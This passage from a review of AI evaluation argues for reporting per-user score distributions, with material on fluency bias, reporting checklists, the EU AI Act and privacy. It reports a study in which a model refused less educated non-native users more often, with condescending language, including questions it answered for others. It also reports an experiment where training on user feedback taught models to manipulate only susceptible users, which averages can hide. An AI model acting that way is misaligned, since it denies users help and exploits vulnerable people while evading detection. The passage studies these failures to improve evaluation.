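DeepSeek-R1 had the best median score, about 0.43, for 593 real people who had described their interests in a survey. Its scores for individuals ranged from zero to above 0.8, and other top models also scored zero for some people. Fostiropoulos and colleagues attribute the spread to differences between users, some of whom have sparse or ambiguous histories. If so, every model should score low for the same people.

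Some of the spread probably comes from small numbers. Suppose a person has only two discoverable interests. A model that names one of them and nothing else has perfect precision and a recall of one half, for a score of 0.67. If it names neither, its score is zero.

The benchmark's public dataset is less suitable for studying individuals because, to protect privacy, the team built each synthetic user from the pooled histories of at least ten people with similar interests. Pooling provides plenty of evidence about every synthetic user and probably smooths out the peculiarities that make real people hard to judge.

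### Worse answers for less educated or less fluent users

Three language models answered questions less accurately when a short biography suggested that the user was less educated or not a native speaker of English. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, an early Claude Opus and Llama 3 on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, with and without a biography before each question. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. On science questions the drops were smaller, and for GPT-4 they were not significant. Overall, accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

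Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of its refusals to less educated users. It sometimes refused to answer questions that it answered correctly for other people.

Language models wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that these were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effect. With real biographies of doctoral students from the US, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama 3 performed essentially the same for all three countries, but Claude did worse for the Iranians. Few people give a chatbot their biography, but a system with memory may store similar information.

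More recent work looks at how people write instead of how they describe themselves. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) notes that most evaluations assume perfect Standard American English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese requests for help with writing into several English versions each, from very poor to excellent in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models, and another model graded the responses.

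A one-point increase in a single aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with a response scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher out of five. The full range of the scale would therefore correspond to a difference of 0.12 to 0.42 points, compared with about 0.21 points for a model ten times larger. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their responses, but requests with weaker organisation and vocabulary tended to get responses with the same weaknesses. People who use a chatbot because they find it hard to write well in English may therefore get worse-written responses.

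The size of the effect is uncertain. The grader's scores correlated only 0.55 with those of human graders, and a machine's imitation of poor English may differ from what learners write. When Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better responses, but better organisation made almost no difference and better grammar was associated with slightly worse responses.

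The cause is also unclear. A request with poor content contains fewer details, so the model may do worse simply because it has less information about what the person wants. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) has models decide on remedies for complaints reworded to suggest different people. It separates GPT-4o-mini's gaps between people of different education and social status into parts due to delivery, structure and content. Only a gap that remains when the content is the same shows that the model treats people differently because of how they write.

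### Harm to a susceptible few

Training can also teach a model to treat a small number of people badly. In a 2024 experiment, Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to behave badly toward only the susceptible users. If manipulation gets approval from some users and disapproval from others, a model that can tell them apart gets the most approval by manipulating only the first group.

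An average is especially poor at detecting a model that manipulates only susceptible users. Suppose 1% of users are susceptible and the model manipulates them in half of their conversations. The rate over all conversations is 0.5%, which could be mistaken for an occasional error. If an evaluator tests the model on 100 random people, there is a 37% chance that none of them is susceptible. Evaluators therefore need to include susceptible users on purpose, real or simulated, and report the rate of bad behaviour for each user.

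Williams and colleagues simulated the users, so their experiment shows what such training can produce, not how often this happens in commercial products. The condescending refusals that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found are a milder case of bad behaviour toward particular users, but they came from a released model. Wang and colleagues raise the related concern, which they did not test, that a model may pass a safety test run without memory and then become unsafe as it builds up a history with a child.

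### Leaderboards that users define

If people differ mainly in what they ask, a leaderboard can let them choose which questions count. Jung and colleagues built such a leaderboard from the LMArena votes. Users select topics, give some extra weight, and see how the ranking changes. They can also read the prompts behind any result.

Ten people with experience developing or evaluating AI tried it, each looking for the best of ten models for a particular job. One had considered Claude Opus the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics that mattered for the task. Another, choosing a model for teaching mathematics, left out advanced topics that the students would never reach. The study doesn't show whether the models they chose then worked better for them.

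Narrow topics bring back the problem of small samples. Dividing 135,634 votes among 400 topics and 53 models leaves about 13 appearances per model in each topic, so a win rate has a standard error of about 14 points, compared with about 5 points for the 53 broader categories. One participant saw a model with a 100% win rate and rightly ignored it because it had so few votes.

Votes are also an imperfect measure of quality. In mathematical comparisons where one answer appeared to be right and the other wrong, voters preferred the right one only 74% of the time. Win rates alone are therefore not a reliable guide for someone who needs correct mathematical answers, even if they choose the topics carefully. Jung and colleagues would like a later version to let users choose a different measure for each type of question. They also warn that users may choose topics and weights that reflect narrow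 goals or their organisation's biases.

Gârbacea and colleagues propose a more automatic approach, in which a system infers a person's topics and style from a few queries and recommends models that similar people liked. This could save effort, but it works only if personal preferences are stable enough to predict.

### Whose needs a benchmark represents

Readers can choose only from the topics in the benchmark. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, distinguish the people who supplied a benchmark's content, such as exam writers or Reddit users, from the people whose needs its scores are supposed to represent. They examined 11 text benchmarks and five collections of captioned images. All 16 documented where their content came from and mentioned an intended use or audience, but none specified that use or audience in a form others could check, such as a data field.

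They also counted spellings, dates, times and units of measurement in the text benchmarks, and found that between 62% and 94% were in American forms. To test whether this can affect scores, they rewrote correct answers to a reading test called DROP in other valid forms, such as a different date format. Under the test's strictest scoring rule, the share marked correct fell from 100% to 33%. There were few examples, so the drop could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 92 points, but even 36 points is large for answers that mean the same thing. A model that adapts its spelling and dates to suit a British user could therefore lose marks for doing so.

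Nayeem and Rafiei offer a checklist for documenting such choices. They audited the tests rather than measuring how models perform for particular people. Their audit can suggest who is missing from a benchmark, but measuring how well a model serves those people requires questions and judgements from them.

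## Reporting rules and how far they are followed

Nayeem and Rafiei's checklist is one of many attempts to standardise what developers publish about their models and tests. Most of the well-known rules cover results by group, and one requires results for each hospital or region. None of them clearly requires developers to report how scores are distributed across individual subjects.

### Groups, sites and individuals

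A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and describes its purpose, training and test results. Mitchell and colleagues introduced the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018; presented at a conference in 2019). They wanted separate results for single groups, such as women, and for intersecting groups, such as Black women. One of their examples is a failed lawsuit against General Motors by Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women. The company had hired white women for office jobs and Black men for factory jobs, and the court refused to consider race and sex together.

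The model card template reprinted in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) also has a line for "variation approaches". A developer could use it to report how much performance varies either between users or between training runs.

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, object to relying on averages in general. They want researchers to break down performance by features of the task and to release the result for every test case. Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research* explains that outside researchers could then do further analyses. They could compute per-subject scores only if each case carried a code for the person who supplied it. Without these codes, Model A's results in the ten-user example would be a list of 1,070 right answers and 130 wrong ones, and nobody could tell that two users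 account for 60 of the errors.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes a similar proposal and comes with an archive of 10 million model responses to 155,000 benchmark items, which shows that releases of this size are feasible.

Medical researchers have more detailed rules. TRIPOD is a family of checklists for studies of models that predict whether a patient has a condition or will develop one. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) presents a version called TRIPOD-Cluster, for data from several clusters, such as hospitals, regions or studies. Item 13a requires performance figures with uncertainty intervals, both overall and for each cluster. Item 13b covers any analysis of how performance varies between clusters.

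If "person" replaced "hospital" in these two items, they would be almost exactly the missing rule. But Debray and colleagues exclude studies whose clusters are repeated measurements of the same individuals. Researchers can also avoid the per-cluster items by ignoring the clusters in their analysis. The guideline then directs them to the original TRIPOD checklist, provided they state that they did not account for clustering.

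The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the general checklist to cover machine learning. Item 23a requires performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic groups. Item 23b covers differences between clusters, such as hospitals or countries, but only "if examined", so a study that didn't look for these differences doesn't have to report anything about them. The separate checklist for abstracts leaves out subgroups, so many readers will see only the overall score.

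The glossary of TRIPOD+AI defines evaluation data as sharing no participants with the training data, which amounts to a subject-wise split. The checklist only requires authors to describe how they divided the data, and none of its 52 subitems covers scores for individual patients. That omission is reasonable for a model that makes one prediction per patient, since each prediction is either right or wrong, but it is a gap for seizure detectors and wearables, which can make thousands of predictions about one person.

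The newest of these frameworks covers AI models in general. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) derives it from 52 papers on evaluation practice. One item is an explanation of how overall and subgroup results relate, including any weighting, so a developer who followed it would have to disclose whether users or records count equally. The accompanying database traces every score through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a single metric, none of which is the person. Results for each test case are optional.

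| Rule | Groups | Sites | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Single and intersecting groups | No specific item | No item |
| Burnell and colleagues | Breakdown by features of the task | No specific item | Every test case, but not necessarily with a code for the person |
| TRIPOD-Cluster | Any planned subgroup analysis | Performance for each site, with intervals | Outside its scope |
| TRIPOD+AI | Key subgroups, with intervals | Differences between sites, if examined | No item |
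| Evaluation Cards | How subgroup and overall results relate | No specific item | Results for each test case optional |

Proposals in narrower fields go further. SzCORE, a framework for seizure detection, calls for reporting every patient's results where possible. For federated learning, Yuan and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of performance across clients.

### The EU's AI Act

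The frameworks above are voluntary unless a journal insists on one, but the European Union's AI Act is law. It requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market. *Annex IV* of the Act says this documentation must include the overall expected accuracy and "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used. It must also include tests for potentially discriminatory impacts and explain why the performance metrics are appropriate.

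Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to describe, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific persons or groups. The technical documentation is for the authorities, so Article 13 matters more to a hospital or employer deciding whether to use a system.

It is unclear how much the words "specific persons" add. On a strict reading, a provider has to know how accuracy varies between individuals, because otherwise the words would be redundant. On a looser reading, "or" means the provider can report on groups alone. The looser reading is easier to apply, since a company that sells to hospitals can't know who the future patients will be. The company could still publish the distribution of accuracy across its test subjects, which would give a patient some idea of the range to expect. But neither provision names a measure, such as the 10th-percentile score, or a minimum number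 of subjects, so a provider could probably comply with a table of accuracy by age and sex.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and a year later for systems embedded in products already covered by EU safety law. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) shows that an amending regulation of 8 July 2026 is now in force. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the changes, it delays the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

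### What researchers and developers actually report

No large study has checked how often researchers publish per-subject distributions, but several have checked for more basic information. For example, in *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration*, Chai, Luo and colleagues (2026) read the methods sections of 50 studies that used WESAD, a public dataset of sensor recordings from 15 people at rest, under stress and while amused.

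| What the study reported | Studies out of 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The type of split | 28 | 42–69% |
| Leave-one-subject-out testing | 13 | 16–40% |
| How it aggregated scores | 11 | 13–35% |
| Which data it used to rescale the signals | 5 | 4–21% |

In 39 of these studies, a reader can't tell whether the average weights people equally or records equally. In 22, a reader can't tell whether the model was trained on data from the people it was tested on, which can change the result greatly. When Chai and colleagues tested one network on the WESAD dataset, its F1 was 0.997 with a random split and 0.579 with leave-one-subject-out testing.

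The last row concerns rescaling, a less familiar problem. How well skin conducts electricity differs greatly between people, so researchers rescale the sensor signal before giving it to a model. If they rescale it using the test person's entire recording, the model benefits from data that a new wristband would not yet have recorded. In leave-one-subject-out tests, this choice alone raised a network's F1 from 0.50 to 0.68. Only five of the 50 studies specified which data they used for rescaling, and four of those five used the test person's own data.

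The audit shows what the papers describe, which may differ from what the researchers did. For example, a study that doesn't name its split may have used a sound one. The 50 studies were also not a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for all work on WESAD.

Developers of large general-purpose models also publish little about differences between users. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most by third parties. The scores covered seven topics, including bias, privacy and differences in performance between groups. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 results with little explanation and 3 enough detail to interpret the results. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

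That comparison probably makes third parties look more thorough than they are. The researchers searched for third-party studies by topic, so nearly every study they found would evaluate that topic. A developer's report got a zero for every topic it left out.

The quarterly figures imply that the developers' 186 reports averaged about 0.7 for reporting differences in performance between groups, which is below the score for a vague mention. Among 16 selected providers, BigScience averaged 2.33, Cohere 2.0, Google 1.33, OpenAI 1.18 and Anthropic 0.67, while four providers scored zero. The study found that reporting on environmental costs and bias had declined, but reporting on performance gaps shows no clear trend. It averaged 0.94 in 2022, 0.61 in 2023, 0.74 in 2024 and 0.68 in the first three quarters of 2025. A perfect score on this topic requires results only for groups, not for individuals.

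The team also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often go ahead only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". If that attitude is common, the AI Act may change practice more than voluntary templates have.

Even ordinary overall scores are often reported without full details, according to the database behind Evaluation Cards, which holds 101,955 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5%.

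Reuel, Chim and colleagues also report that the median benchmark had three of 28 documentation fields filled in (10.7%). This is weaker evidence of poor reporting, because the database takes many of those fields from separate documentation cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. Some of the missing information may be in the benchmarks' own papers.

### Privacy

A table of per-subject scores can reveal information about the people in it. A low score from a speech recogniser may suggest a speech disorder, for example, and a patient's results from a seizure detector may show how many seizures they had. Leaving out names does not always hide who the participants are. If the table lists ages and only one participant was over 70, anyone who knows that person took part can find their row.

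Separate tables can also reveal more together than either does alone. Suppose a report on the ten users lists their scores without names and gives averages of 70% for the five women and 92% for the five men. Only one way of dividing the scores between the women and the men fits those averages, and it puts both 40% scores among the women. Someone who knows a woman in the study can then tell that there is a two-in-five chance her score was 40%. If a report gives an average for all ten people and another for nine of them, a reader can work out the tenth person's score exactly.

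The simplest way to protect participants' privacy is to publish their scores sorted by value, without ages, diagnoses or the dataset's participant codes. Evaluators can report group results separately, with a minimum group size, after checking that nobody can combine the tables to identify individuals. Researchers who need the full data can apply for access under an agreement not to identify anyone. In very small studies, evaluators may have to choose between publishing the list of scores and the group averages, or ask participants for permission to publish both.

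With many users, evaluators can protect privacy by adding random noise to the counts, as in differential privacy. The number of users below 70% accuracy changes by at most one when one person joins or leaves the dataset. At a common privacy setting (ε = 1), hiding one person's presence takes noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. Noise of that size would shift the share of low scorers by about 0.01 percentage points among 10,000 users, but by 14 points among ten.

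### Missing demographic data

Reporting results by group requires personal information that developers often lack. They may never have asked for it, and privacy law restricts the collection of sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health. The AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards. The 2026 amendment widened this legal basis, but users may still decline to provide the data.

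People who decline to answer may differ from those who answer, so evaluators should report them as a separate group instead of dropping them.

| First language | Users | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 600 | 85% |
| Another language | 200 | 75% |
| Not stated | 200 | 65% |

The gap between the first two groups is 10 points. If everyone who declined to answer had another first language, that group's average would fall to 70% and the gap would be 15 points. If they were all native speakers, the gap would be 5 points. The gap could also fall outside this range if, for example, the lowest scorers among them were mostly in one group. Dropping these 200 people from a report would hide this uncertainty and the users the system serves worst.

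Per-subject scores would show that some people get poor results even if nobody had answered the question about language. A developer could then invite a sample of users to volunteer their details, to find out whether the low scorers have anything in common.

### Selective reporting

The more ways there are to break down a result, the easier it is to find one that suits the author. A developer who wants Model A to look fair could report its interquartile range, which is zero, or divide the ten users into two groups that both average 81%. A critic could search for the widest gap instead. If a model worked equally well for everyone and someone tested 20 independent breakdowns at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" difference would be

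1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The main remedy is to choose the measures, groups and thresholds before seeing the results, publish that plan, and then report everything in it. TRIPOD+AI requires authors to say where readers can find the study's protocol, or that they didn't prepare one, which at least makes a missing plan visible. The Evaluation Cards framework includes an item on how evaluators handled multiple comparisons.

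One standard method is Holm's correction, which Chai and colleagues used in their own experiment. With 20 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The method limits the chance of any false finding to 5%, but it also makes real gaps harder to detect, especially in small groups. Evaluators should therefore plan only a few main comparisons and label any others exploratory.

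Releasing the result for every test case, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, also helps, because outsiders can then try breakdowns missing from the paper. But if the cases carry codes for each person, the release raises the privacy problem again. Controlled access is a reasonable compromise, since a few independent researchers are enough to check for selective reporting.

### A sample report

The report below is for Model A in the ten-user example. It assumes that none of the ten users supplied training data and that the five women and five men have the averages given above. An existing framework covers the lines marked "Rule", while those marked "Inferred" extend a framework to individual subjects. The TRIPOD checklists apply only to medical prediction models, so developers of other models would be borrowing from them. Ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals.

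| Line | Result for Model A | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Classifying records from new users | Rule: model cards |
| Test data | 10 users and 1,200 records | Rule: TRIPOD+AI |
| Records per user | 50 for eight users, 400 for two | Inferred from TRIPOD-Cluster, which covers the sample size of each site |
| Split | Subject-wise | Rule: TRIPOD+AI |
| Protocol | Public; it set the main measure, the 70% threshold and the breakdown by sex before testing | Rule: TRIPOD+AI for the link, Evaluation Cards for the contents |
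| Pooled average | 89.2% (80% to 98%) | Rule: TRIPOD+AI |
| Subject average (main measure) | 81% (65% to 97%) | Inferred from the item on weighting in Evaluation Cards |
| Subject average by sex | Women 70% (36% to 100%), men 92% (89% to 95%) | Rule for group results: model cards and TRIPOD+AI; equal weight for each user is inferred |
| Spread between users, without sampling noise | Standard deviation of about 21 points (15 to 40) | Inferred from TRIPOD-Cluster, item 13b |
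| Each user's score | Two at 40% (28% to 54%), six at 90% (79% to 96%), two at 95% (92% to 97%) | Inferred from TRIPOD-Cluster, item 13a |
| 10th-percentile score | 40% | Inferred from "specific persons" in Annex IV |
| Users below 70% | 2 of 10 (6% to 51%) | Inferred from "specific persons" in Annex IV |
| Difference from Model B | Better for eight users, worse for two; mean +1 point (−15 to +17) | Inferred from the item on comparing models in TRIPOD+AI |
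| Consent | All ten users agreed to the publication of their scores and of the averages by sex | Inferred from the item on consent in TRIPOD+AI |
| Limitations | Few users, and no repeat sessions to show whether the low scores last | Rule: TRIPOD+AI |

The intervals for the averages are rough because they assume scores follow a bell curve, which these scores do not. The interval for men is too narrow. All five men in the test scored at least 90%, but if the model worked badly for one man in five, a sample of five would still include none of those men about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). The developer should test more people before telling men they can expect about 92%.

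The same report would still fit on a page if it covered thousands of users. A cumulative curve would replace the list of scores, and the developer could add noise to the counts instead of asking every user for permission.
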